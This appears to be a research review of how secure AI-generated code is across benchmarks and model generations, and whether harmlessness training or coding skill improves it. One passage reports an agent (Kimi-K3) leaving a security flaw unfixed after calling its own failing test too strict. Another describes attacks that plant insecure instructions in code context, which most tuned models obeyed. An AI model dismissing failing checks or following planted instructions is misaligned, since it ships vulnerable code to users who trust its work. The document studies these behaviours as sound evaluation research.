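*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) left the insecure-code tests unchanged and reported no new results for them. It repeated the cyberattack test on a partly different set of models, and average compliance fell from 52% to 28%. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the drop to developers paying more attention to the problem, since models seldom refuse technical requests unless specifically trained to.

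CyberSecEval also includes prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these, but Code Llama 70B, which had become about as good as the leading models at refusing to help with attacks, refused 70%. Such refusals would inflate its score on the insecure-code tests, though those tests use ordinary programming requests, which should trigger far fewer refusals.

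Meta ran the insecure-code tests again in July 2024 for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, with GPT-4 Turbo. On autocomplete, the detector flagged 30.6% of Llama's answers and 29.8% of GPT-4 Turbo's, practically a tie. On the instruct test, it flagged 38.6% and 35.2%, respectively. The much smaller Llama 3 8B had fewer flagged answers on the instruct test, which Wan and colleagues took as confirmation that larger models write more insecure code. GPT-4 Turbo does not fit this pattern well, because it had fewer flagged answers on both tests than the older GPT-4 had in the leaderboard file, yet it was probably not the worse coder.

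Between the first and third versions of CyberSecEval, refusals of attack requests became much more common, while the share of insecure code stayed at about a third. If refusal training carried over strongly to ordinary code, that share would probably have fallen. This is only a loose comparison, because the models and their coding skill also changed, but it fits better with the view that harmlessness training has little effect on code security than with the view that it makes code more secure.

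Wan and colleagues recommend filtering insecure code with a tool called Code Shield, which runs the Insecure Code Detector on a model's output and can block what it flags. CyberSecEval can't measure how well this works because it scores answers with the same rules. A system that blocked every flagged answer would pass every test, even though about a fifth of the insecure answers would still get through. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector checks for obviously insecure practices and misses subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic.

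Other researchers kept using the prompts, including on new models in 2026, sometimes with a different detector. Liu and colleagues considered the pattern matching too inaccurate and scored the instruct answers with Amazon's CodeGuru analyser. For six models, including their own, it rated between 64.5% and 80.8% of answers secure. The researchers found it interesting that Alibaba's Qwen3 models, when given a system prompt that emphasised safety, could write more secure code than OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Sonnet 4, whose developers put more emphasis on safety. The prompt may account for that, so the result is weak evidence about the models' training, but it does show that a model's reputation for safety is a poor guide to how secure its code is.

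### Do the prompts test security at all?

The most detailed criticism came from *SecCodePLT* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a rival benchmark. It used a language model to assess about 300 of CyberSecEval's Python prompts, covering eight CWEs. The model rated only 68% of the prompts as related to security, and only 42% as describing the original code well enough for a model to reproduce what it did.

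The worst case was CWE-338, the use of predictable random numbers where an attacker must not be able to guess them. Only 4 of the 30 prompts for it described a situation where security mattered. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored almost 100% on these tasks, but the code it wrote generated no random numbers. It passed because the language model that wrote the instructions had left out the part that made the original code dangerous.

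Yang and colleagues blame the automated pipeline. A rule can match a line that is harmless in its context, but a fragment cut from a larger program often lacks the context needed to tell, and the instruction leaves out still more detail. A prompt that never calls for the risky operation lets every model pass, which makes differences between models look smaller than they are. Yang and colleagues had an interest in finding fault, and their own judge was a language model, but they say they tuned its instructions to give CyberSecEval the best possible score. The random-number example also doesn't depend on the judge, since anyone can read the code.

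The replacement benchmark starts with 153 tasks that experts wrote for 27 CWEs, each with a vulnerable solution, a fixed one, and tests for function and security. Automated rewriting expands these to 1,345 tasks. For most weaknesses, the benchmark runs the code with inputs designed to trigger the flaw. It uses rules where a test would not work, as with random numbers.

Yang and colleagues ran four models on it: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Code Llama 34B Instruct. GPT-4o did best, with about 55% secure code, and most models scored lower than they had on CyberSecEval. Telling the models which weakness to watch for raised the secure rate by roughly 20 points, so they could avoid a good part of the insecure code when prompted. Larger models tended to be more secure, the reverse of what Meta had found. Llama 3.1 70B even beat Code Llama 34B, which is specialized for code, and Yang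 and colleagues attributed this to Llama 3.1's larger size.

CyberSecEval can pass a program that doesn't parse, as long as no rule matches, while *SecCodePLT* doesn't count a program as secure if it crashes or doesn't parse. This difference helps weak coders on CyberSecEval and strong ones on *SecCodePLT*, which could explain part of the reversal. Four models are too few to tell how much of the trend would remain after accounting for it.

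Yang and colleagues also measured how often models refused to carry out the steps of a cyberattack on a simulated company network. In the two most dangerous categories, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 94% and 90% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 8% and 10%. GPT-4o also wrote the most secure code of the four models tested on secure coding, so a model evidently does not need to refuse often to write relatively secure code. Yang and colleagues did not give Claude the secure-coding tasks, so their results do not show whether a model that refuses far more often writes more secure code.

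## Whether better coding models write safer code

Comparing the security of two models' code also compares their coding skill, so researchers studying harmlessness training need to know how skill alone affects security. Meta's 2023 results suggested that models that are better at coding write less secure code, while Yang and colleagues' results a year later suggested the opposite. Since 2025, researchers have tested much stronger models, mostly checking separately whether the code works and whether it is secure. Their conclusions still sound contradictory, partly because people confuse three claims about coding skill: that it makes code less secure, that it makes no difference to security, and that it improves security, but more slowly than it improves function.

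### A growing gap can hide progress

Many of these studies report a gap: the share of tasks with working code minus the share with code that is both working and secure. Write *f* for the share with working code and *q* for the secure-given-working rate. Then

$$\text{gap} = f - fq = f(1 - q)$$

Suppose a new model solves 90% of the tasks, its predecessor solved 50%, and a third of each model's working programs are secure. The gap grows from 33 points to 60, although the new model's working code is as safe as the old one's. The gap can also grow while working code gets safer. The better guide is *q*, which falls if skill makes code less safe and stays level if skill makes no difference.

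*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects. An agent, meaning a model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, receives a project with a feature missing and a description of what the feature should do. Functional tests check the feature, and hidden tests then check for the original vulnerability. In the 2026 ICML conference version, Zhao and colleagues report that an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of the 186 tasks correctly and securely. Of the agents' working solutions, 79.3% were insecure.

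Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, has been running SusVibes on commercial agents. In spring 2026, its *Is AI Coding Safe?* concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working code on 84.4% of the tasks, but code that was also secure on only 7.8%. *Two New Models Tested, Two Key Takeaways* shows that this had changed by autumn. The table combines scores from both rounds, but only for models that ran in the same agent software, because the choice of software alone can change a model's score a lot.

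| Agent software | Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure given working | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 27.6% | 45.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% | 47.5 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% | 48.0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 59.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% | 41.3 |
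| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% | 40.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% | 49.8 |

The gap widened by nine points from Fable 5.0 to Fable 5.1, but a larger share of the working code was secure. The gap hardly changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while the secure share of working code rose by 12 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that security had worsened in the first case and stalled in the second.

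The samples are fairly small. Fable 5.1's 42.9% is 67 out of 156 working patches, and Endor Labs runs each task once, so either of those two steps could be mostly luck. But both go in the same direction, and the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is far too large to be luck. Memorised fixes could also raise the scores, and Endor Labs' *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* describes a safeguard against them. Some tasks don't measure general skill fairly, so Endor Labs leaves them out of the score and uses them as traps. If an agent passes one, Endor Labs looks more closely for signs that it recalled the known fix. The scores slightly overstate how secure the agents' code is by default because, according to Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5, Take Two*, the agents are told to follow security best practices, though not that the missing code is security-critical.

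### Successive versions on the same small tasks

Each of CWEval's 119 tasks is to write a single function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python. Two groups have used these tasks to follow model families over time. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They sampled ten answers per task and counted a task as solved if at least one passed. The gap shrank by 21.6 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and by 12.9 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Llama's gap did not change significantly.

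The title is hard to reconcile with these results. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement in the GPT and Claude models marginal, at about five points, but that figure matches only the early steps in each series. Both families became clearly safer over the whole series.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 32 models from seven developers and 100 answers per task. The share of single answers that were both working and secure rose in every family. For OpenAI, the gap between this share and the share of all working answers fell from 30 points with GPT-4o to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's gap barely moved, from about 31 points with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is again misleading here, because Google's share of working answers rose from 69% to 94%, so the secure share of its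 working code rose from about 55% to 70%.

CWEval is older than most of these models, so some of them may have seen its tasks in training. Santos de Moura and colleagues point out that such exposure can't explain why some weaknesses persist. It could still explain part of the improvement, which is a reason to give the SusVibes results more weight.

Newer versions also did worse on particular weaknesses. In a task that requires searching text, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, while the newest ones treat the search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can then write a pattern that takes practically forever to match. Both groups also found that the newest OpenAI models, unlike the oldest, write C code that reads past the end of a block of memory. Cannavale and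 colleagues attribute this to newer models trying clever pointer arithmetic where older ones wrote conservative C. In these cases, skill plausibly makes code less safe. But CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks, and across all the tasks the gains outweigh these losses.

The claim that security improves more slowly than function is clearest in a study by Ilya Kabanov, a former Google manager for cloud AI safety and security and founder of the research lab The Weather Report. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, paid for the study. Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* states that The Weather Report kept full control over the design, analysis and conclusions. Kabanov used CyberSecEval and SusVibes to test four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models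 make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of tasks correctly, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and were free of the security flaw being tested for.

Checkmarx reports that 24% to 36% of the working code was secure, while Lagonsin gives the same range as a share of all answers. Because so many answers worked, the two readings differ by only a few points, and under either, most working programs contained the flaw the task was designed to expose.

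Since 2023, the security of model-written code has improved more slowly than its function, but that pattern fits the past few months less well. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the share of SusVibes tasks with working code rose by 4 percentage points, while the share with code that both worked and was secure rose by 22. The first share rose less because it was already close to its ceiling.

### Models of the same age

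Among models from the same period, coding skill predicts security poorly. Wu and colleagues tested six agents on their benchmark, which rebuilds parts of real projects with known vulnerabilities. Five of the agents wrote working code on about 90% of the tasks, but the share that was also secure ranged from 16.4% for Kimi-K3 to 25.1% for Claude Fable 5. The sixth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote working code on only 73.6% of the tasks but still produced working, secure code more often than Kimi-K3. In one of Kabanov's tests, the model with the most correct code ranked last on security.

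*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* appears to contain the best recent case for the claim that greater coding skill makes a model's code less safe. Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the tasks from SecCodePLT, Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and scanned the answers with CodeQL. GPT-4o was the best coder of the eight but had the highest share of answers with the targeted flaw, at 15.0%, compared with 6.0% for Code Llama 34B. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, however, GPT-4o was more secure than Code Llama 34B.

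The scoring probably explains the reversal. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues did not test whether the code worked, so a weak model could score as safe by writing broken code. Their cleanest comparison is between Code Llama 7B and 34B. The 34B model had fewer targeted flaws on two benchmarks (6.0% against 9.8%, and 9.9% against 19.0%). It had more only on Meta's CyberSecEval (17.8% against 12.8%).

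Newer models write safer code, but among models of the same age, those that code better often do not write safer code. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from something other than general coding skill, such as developers' choices in training, but nobody outside the companies can check this. OpenAI's models lead on security in several of these tests, though not on SusVibes in the autumn, which would fit such a difference between developers.

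Harmlessness training is another candidate, because newer versions have usually had more or better post-training of every kind. Llama is a small piece of evidence against it. Cannavale and colleagues note that Meta's documentation for Llama 4 describes extensive testing to keep the model from enabling catastrophic cyberattacks. In their tests, Llama 4 Scout still put a path-traversal or cross-site-scripting flaw into practically every working answer on the tasks for those weaknesses. (Cross-site scripting means that a web page displays text from a user without making it harmless first, so that the text can run as a program in another visitor's browser.)

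### Why Veracode's average barely moves

The claim that skill makes no difference rests largely on reports from Veracode, another seller of security testing. Its 2025 *GenAI Code Security Report* found that code from more than 100 models was secure 55% of the time on average. The 2026 report put the average at 56%. GPT-5.5 did best that year with 68%, below the 72% scored by the previous leader, GPT-5 Mini.

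Veracode gives each model 80 functions to complete, 20 for each of four weaknesses, and scans the results with its own static analyser. It checks whether the code compiles but not whether it does its job. The average secure rates for the four weaknesses are very far apart: 87% for weak cryptography, 83% for SQL injection, 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. (In log injection, an attacker forges log entries by slipping a line break into text that the program records.)

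A model that always got the first pair right and always failed the second would score 50%. Six of the eleven models in the 2026 round scored between 50% and 53%. The "ceiling" that Veracode describes therefore mostly reflects failures on cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode explains that a parameterised query is always the safe choice, but a model that sees a single function often can't tell whether text comes from a user and needs cleaning. The cross-site scripting and log injection tasks partly test what a model does when it lacks information, and it isn't obvious that better programming skill should help with that.

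Still, the missing context doesn't fully explain the flat average. Models also fail nearly all of CWEval's log injection tasks, and OpenAI's models learned to avoid cross-site scripting there, while Alibaba's Qwen models did not. Veracode's figures support the narrower claim that some common weaknesses have hardly declined despite several years of progress in coding.

Veracode also found that reasoning models did slightly better than others, averaging 56% against 51%. It suspects that the reasoning steps work as an internal code review. But reasoning models also tend to be newer, and the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of being newer. When Kabanov asked models to reason harder, security did not improve and the number of working solutions halved. Wu and colleagues found that agents that took more steps did not write more secure code either.

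### Insecure code in the training data

Veracode says its results are flat because models learn from public code, which contains both secure and insecure ways of doing most things. In its view, models learn that either way is legitimate, and the results change slowly because public code does.

Wu and colleagues found direct evidence of copying when they had security experts read 120 failed attempts, 20 per model. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 had more word-for-word copies than any other model. Agents' code was also at least as secure when they rebuilt a whole part of a project as when they filled in missing code in an existing file. Wu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code leads the model to reproduce the original.

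Models apparently take the easiest route that the language or the prompt offers, as Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude. In some CWEval tasks, the code must check a signed token, and the insecure answers accept any signing algorithm of a certain type. Python's library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it reads a token, and only 4% of working Python answers had the flaw, compared with 73% in Go. Other tasks involve reading YAML, a format for configuration files that can contain instructions to create objects. There, 80% of working answers were insecure in Python, where the prompt imports an unsafe loader, and none were in JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe. The same models wrote all of this code, so a lack of security knowledge can't explain the differences.

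Training data explains where the flaws come from better than why some have gone away. OpenAI's flagship models went from frequent cross-site scripting flaws on CWEval to none, and DeepSeek's improved a great deal, while Qwen's stayed at the maximum. These developers presumably train on much the same public code, so something else in their training must differ, whether in how they filter the code or in what they do after pretraining.

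### Rewards for passing functional tests

Developers now train agents with rewards for passing tests, which could make security a lower priority, as Ji and colleagues feared benchmarks would. Wu and colleagues suspect that such training has shaped which flaws remain. Across the six models they tested, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks about exposing private information. A good C programmer includes bounds checks unasked, but which data a web service should withhold is a policy decision that functional tests rarely check.

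In one attempt, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of YAML files. It read eleven other files, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project, ran 33 checks it had written itself, and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The result passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a default parser that lets an uploaded file specify which Java classes to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the parser. In other attempts, Kimi-K3's own tests exposed a security problem, but the model left it unfixed on the grounds that the test was too strict.

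All of this evidence is indirect, since nobody has trained the same model with and without such rewards and compared the security of its code. Working code also became more secure as this training expanded, contrary to a strong version of the theory, in which training for function drives out security. The evidence on models specialised for coding is mixed. Qwen 3 Coder was clearly the least secure Qwen flagship on six of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at most closely, but Veracode's averages for coding models and general models are practically the same (51% and 52%). The evidence better fits a weaker version of the theory, in which models learn security from rewards for passing tests only where it coincides with function.

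### Knowledge that models do not apply

Patir and colleagues use the term "knowledge-actuation gap" for cases where a model has learned a security principle but does not follow it in its code. Kabanov audited several such cases, in which the model described the right defence in its planning notes but then wrote vulnerable code.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested 3,500 programs written by seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used an analyser from Cobalt AI, a company they run, that searches for a specific input that triggers a flaw. It flagged 55.8% of the programs. In a smaller experiment, they took 89 programs for which the analyser had found such an input and asked the models that had written them for a security review. The models identified the program as vulnerable in 70 cases (78.7%). That figure probably overstates the models' knowledge,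 because they reviewed only vulnerable programs and a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

If models know more than they apply, reminding them should help. In another of Blain and Noiseux's experiments, with 50 prompts and five older models, an instruction to apply security best practices lowered the flaw rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%. That is ten programs out of 250. The effect ranged from a 12-point drop for Mistral Large to a 2-point rise for Llama 3.3, and it was practically nil for memory allocation, where this line of C is typical:

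```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

With 32-bit arithmetic, if *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, the multiplication overflows and the program reserves four bytes for a billion integers. Most computers now use 64-bit sizes, where the same number causes no overflow. There is therefore some reason to leave out the check in code meant for a modern machine, even when the prompt asks for care, so this is a rather harsh test of whether reminders work.

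Wu and colleagues got a much larger effect from newer models. They added one sentence, asking for an implementation "free of any plausible vulnerabilities", to each task. The share of tasks with working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 15.6 points for Qwen3.8-Max and by 16.9 points for GLM-5.3, while the share with working code hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence removed roughly a third of the cases in which code worked but was insecure, so the model was evidently able to avoid those flaws but did not do so by default.

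Kabanov's reminder to follow best practice added only 1 to 8 points on SusVibes. The tasks, models and wording all differ from Wu and colleagues', so it is hard to say why the gain was so small. More structured help had a larger effect. When models had to write a threat model first (a list of who might attack the program and how), the share of working, secure answers rose to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%, but used four to five times as much computation as simply writing the code. Yan and colleagues had earlier asked models to list likely vulnerabilities before writing. This reduced targeted flaws by 1.9% on average, but by 12.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the best coder, had a poor record by default and gained the most from its own warnings, as one would expect if skill brings security knowledge that a model doesn't automatically use.

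Reminders have limits even for the strongest models. When Wu and colleagues added a reminder sentence, three of the four models reached about 50% on path handling, memory safety and the safe reading of stored objects. Scores remained among the lowest on tasks about exposing information or about which internal addresses a server should refuse to contact. The agents may lack the knowledge, but often the task doesn't state the policy they would need to follow.

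*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* reports that giving a model security requirements selected for each task in the DualGauge benchmark raised the share of tasks on which it passed every security test from 44.1% to 78.0%. The share on which its code was both working and secure did not rise significantly, mostly because the stricter code failed functional tests that assumed values the task had never stated. If harmlessness training makes models more careful programmers, it should therefore mainly reduce the flaws that a simple reminder can remove.

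## Base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions

A base model and its instruction-tuned version share their size and pretraining, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies' models. In all nine such pairs from two studies, the tuned version wrote somewhat more secure code on ordinary tasks. Harmlessness training probably doesn't explain much of this improvement, because in one of the studies the models tuned only on coding exercises improved the most on average.

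### Six models before and after ordinary tuning

In 2024, He and colleagues proposed a way to train models on examples of secure and insecure code. To find out what those examples added, they also instruction-tuned six base models without security data. They trained the three code models on 33,000 coding instructions with answers, and the three general-purpose models on 18,000 single-turn conversations between users and chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

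The test has 60 scenarios, such as hashing a password, unpacking a zip file or looking up a user in a database. He and colleagues adapted 42 of them from examples supplied with the analyser CodeQL and took 18 from earlier work. Each scenario supplies the opening lines of a program, and the model writes the rest 100 times. The researchers discard programs that don't parse or compile, and CodeQL checks the others for the one weakness that the scenario targets. The secure rate is the share of the remaining programs in which CodeQL doesn't find that weakness.

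| Model | Tuned on | Secure rate, base | Secure rate, tuned | Change (points) | HumanEval change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | Coding instructions | 55.6% | 62.9% | +7.3 | +5.5 |
| StarCoder-3B | Coding instructions | 60.3% | 68.3% | +8.0 | +9.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Coding instructions | 57.0% | 66.6% | +9.6 | +8.2 |
| Phi-2 | Conversations | 67.1% | 69.9% | +2.8 | −2.9 |
| Llama2-7B | Conversations | 55.8% | 59.2% | +3.4 | −0.1 |
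| Mistral-7B | Conversations | 55.5% | 63.1% | +7.6 | +8.0 |

The mean gain is about 6.5 points. He et al. conclude that the tuned models remain highly insecure because standard instruction tuning has no mechanism for dealing with security. They are clearly right that the models remain insecure, since 30% to 41% of the tuned models' programs still had the targeted flaw, but their explanation is a bit too strong. Demonstrations can affect security without mentioning it. If the answers in the tuning data use safe functions more often than the average public repository does, a model that imitates them will too.

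Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL misses many flaws, but this is probably less of a problem here than elsewhere, because most of the scenarios come from CodeQL's own examples and so match its rules. In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) used a similar benchmark that reuses some of these scenarios. They manually checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed and found all of them secure. The lack of functional tests matters more, because a program that does the wrong thing counts as secure as long as it parses.

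### Which flaws went away

For StarCoder-1B, He and colleagues published the results for each scenario. The secure rate rose in 26 scenarios, fell in 11 and stayed the same in 23. In ten of those 23, it was zero both before and after tuning.

The changes vary widely between scenarios. Three scenarios ask for nearly the same thing, a Python program that reads an incoming YAML file, and on these the secure rate rose from about 30% to 100%. They account for almost half of the model's net gain. The average gain over the other 57 scenarios is about four percentage points. On some tasks, tuning made the model's code much less secure. When the task was to generate a random integer as a password in JavaScript, 93% of the base model's programs were secure and none of the tuned model's were. On a task about a web link that opens in a new window, the secure rate fell from 99% to 14%.

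The pattern looks more like new coding habits, some safer than the old ones and some less safe, than a more careful disposition. A model that had become careful about other people's security would presumably not start generating guessable passwords.

The unevenness also limits how much anyone can conclude from the averages. With 100 samples per scenario, the rate for each scenario is fairly precise, but the overall result depends on which 60 scenarios the researchers happened to choose. The changes for StarCoder-1B have a standard deviation of about 31 points, so the standard error of the mean change is

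$$\frac{31}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 4.0$$

With a different set of 60 scenarios, this model could easily have shown no gain, or a gain of 15 points. All six models improved, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it seems, because they all answered the same scenarios and a lucky choice of scenarios would have helped them all.

### Gains without harmlessness training

The three models tuned on coding instructions gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 4.6 for the three tuned on conversations. The conversations come from assistants with harmlessness training, so a model that imitates them might pick up some of their caution, whereas coding exercises presumably contain very few refusals. If that caution carried over to code, we would expect the models tuned on conversations to gain more, but they gained less. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution, because the two groups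 also differ in their base models, the number of examples and how much code the examples contain. But it does show that models can gain seven to ten points without harmlessness training, so a gain of that size between a base model and a commercial chat version can't be attributed to harmlessness training without further evidence.

Coding skill is a better candidate. Across the six models, the change in the secure rate follows the change in the HumanEval score closely (the correlation is 0.95). The best-fitting line is

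$$\Delta_{\text{secure}} \approx 4.0 + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{HumanEval}}$$

so a model that gained nothing on HumanEval would still have become about four points more secure. Llama2-7B and Phi-2 fit this roughly, with gains of about three points and no improvement on HumanEval. Six models are very few for a calculation like this, though. With MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the correlation is only 0.67 and depends heavily on Phi-2, whose MBPP score dropped by eight points.

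He and colleagues also tested the developers' own tuned releases of two of these models. CodeLlama-Instruct had a secure rate of 63.1%, above its base model's 57.0% but below the 66.6% of the version tuned only on coding exercises. Mistral-Instruct scored 54.7%, slightly below its base model's 55.5% and well below the 63.1% of the version tuned on conversations. So tuning doesn't always help, and whatever harmlessness data the developers included did not raise their models' secure rates above those of the control versions.

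### Three matched pairs from 2026

The more recent study, *Hidden in the Comments* from the University of Oxford (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026), tested four base models and six instruction-tuned models, all open and with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They include three matched pairs, from the DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5 and Granite 4.0 families.

Each model completed 700 ordinary Python tasks once. Five detectors then scored the code. They included a static analyser, a tool that traces where user input ends up, and a small language model. A program counted as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of at least medium severity. The models also completed 700 small web programs in which the existing code contained an instruction to do something insecure. The study is mainly about this second condition, because coding assistants read a lot of text that their users didn't write.

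| Pair | Vulnerable on ordinary tasks: base | Tuned | Vulnerable with an insecure instruction: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 4.7% | 3.0% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% | 3.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 3B | 4.4% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 84.1% |
| Mean of all ten models, by type | 4.3% | 3.3% | 86.5% | 84.5% |

On the ordinary tasks, the three base models together wrote about 96 vulnerable programs out of 2,100 and their tuned versions about 58, which is a small difference in absolute terms but 40% fewer. Considered separately, only the Granite pair shows a difference clearly too large to be chance. The rates are low because most of these tasks offer little opportunity for a vulnerability, as Munir and colleagues point out. The study by He and colleagues used only scenarios chosen for their potential flaws, which is why its models failed about ten times as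 often.

The scoring could also account for some of the 40%. Munir and colleagues include refusals in the total but count a refusal as vulnerable only if it comes with insecure code. They report checking that each completion did the requested task, which suggests that refusals were rare. But each of the six paired models produced only about 12 to 33 vulnerable programs, so a few refusals or unfinished programs would noticeably change the comparison.

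With an insecure instruction in the surrounding code, both kinds of model wrote vulnerable programs most of the time. The group means differed by only 2.0 points, but that alone doesn't show that the groups are equivalent, so Munir and colleagues ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 10 points would be too small to matter. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.5 to +9.5 points, which is within that margin, so the test found the groups equivalent. It would not have done so with a margin of 5 points. In each matched pair, the tuned model was a little less likely to write vulnerable code, and for Granite the interval (5.3 to 11.0 points) extended slightly beyond the 10-point margin.

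In this second condition, the insecure behaviour is part of what the model is told to do, so the test differs from one of ordinary code security. It is still relevant to harmlessness training, because a model that had learned to avoid harm in general might ignore such an instruction or write a safe version instead. These tuned models seldom did either. Munir and colleagues suggest this is because insecure code looks like any other code, so it doesn't trigger a refusal the way an overtly harmful request does.

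Granite improved most in both conditions. IBM releases Granite 4.0 with security and governance assurances, but the ones the study mentions are signed model files and a certificate for how the company manages AI. These don't show what the model learned, so they aren't evidence that harmlessness training caused the improvement.

Munir and colleagues describe the models in their study as lightly safety-tuned. They left out the heavily trained commercial systems, in which an effect of harmlessness training should be easiest to see. In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) tested two commercial models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and found no flaws in the code they wrote from neutral prompts, compared with 2% and 12% for two open models. But they state that comparing such different models does not isolate the effect of preference training.

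### Skill, format and refusals change together

Instruction tuning changes what a model can do, what kind of prompt suits it and whether it sometimes declines requests. Each of these changes can affect the model's secure rate, and a comparison of base and tuned models measures their combined effect.

Task format can greatly affect how a tuned model compares with its base version. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base coding models with their instruction-tuned versions on whether their code works. Some tasks required completing a function from a description in the code, and others required filling a gap in the middle of a program. The tuned version scored higher in all 14 comparisons on completion tasks but lower in 18 of 21 on gap-filling. On one gap-filling benchmark, DeepSeek-Coder 33B fell from 64.3% to 11.0% after tuning, although the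 same tuning slightly improved its score on completing functions. The model could evidently still program, but it had become much worse at answering in the form that gap-filling requires.

This problem also affects security tests. On gap-filling tasks, a tuned model would produce a lot of broken code, which distorts its secure rate whether the benchmark counts that code as clean or discards it. The tests by He and colleagues probably favour the tuned models a little, because base models received only the opening lines of the program, while tuned models also received an instruction that named the language and described what the code should do. Munir and colleagues gave each tuned model the chat format it was trained on and gave the base models a plain prompt with headings. These choices are sensible, since a base model has no chat format, but they mean that the two versions were not tested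 with the same prompts.

Refusals are less of a concern in the 2024 experiment. He and colleagues began the tuned model's answer with the opening lines of the program, so the model was already partway through the code and was unlikely to refuse.

The difference in format also makes it hard to check whether a reminder to write secure code helps a tuned model less than its base model. He and colleagues added such a reminder for four tuned models, and their secure rates rose by 1.8 to 4.5 points. A base model hasn't learned to follow requests, so if a reminder didn't help it, nobody could tell whether it lacked the knowledge to write secure code or didn't treat the reminder as an instruction.

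The secure rate is also a poor measure of how much usable code a base model writes. CodeLlama-7B's base version had a secure rate of 57.0% in He and colleagues' scenarios, but when Li and colleagues ran it on CWEval, only 8.9% of its answers both worked and were secure. The other three base models they tested scored between 6.1% and 12.5%. Li and colleagues compared these models only with versions trained on secure code, so their results don't show how ordinary tuning would have changed this combined rate. It might well have risen by more than the secure rate did, because more of the code would work.

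The tuning technique also seems to matter. *Astraios* (2024) compared several ways of instruction-tuning code models. Updating all of a model's weights, or using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, led to less insecure code than the other techniques. For their three larger models, He and colleagues used LoRA, and they updated all the weights of the smaller ones.

### No study has followed security through each stage

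Testing the security of a model's code after supervised tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning would show at which stage it changes. No published study appears to have done this for ordinary post-training.

Some studies come close to this comparison. Liu and colleagues scored a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before their training, after a supervised stage and after reinforcement learning. Its secure rate on CyberSecEval's instruct tasks rose from 64.9% to 68.2% and then 76.6%. But the model was already instruction-tuned when they began, and both stages trained it to write secure code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) follows a supervised stage with preference training, and both stages also aim at security. *From SFT to RL* (2026) covers supervised, preference and reinforcement training, but for models that detect vulnerabilities in existing code. Chang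 and colleagues tested 12 versions of a Qwen coding model saved during supervised tuning, but only for whether the code worked.

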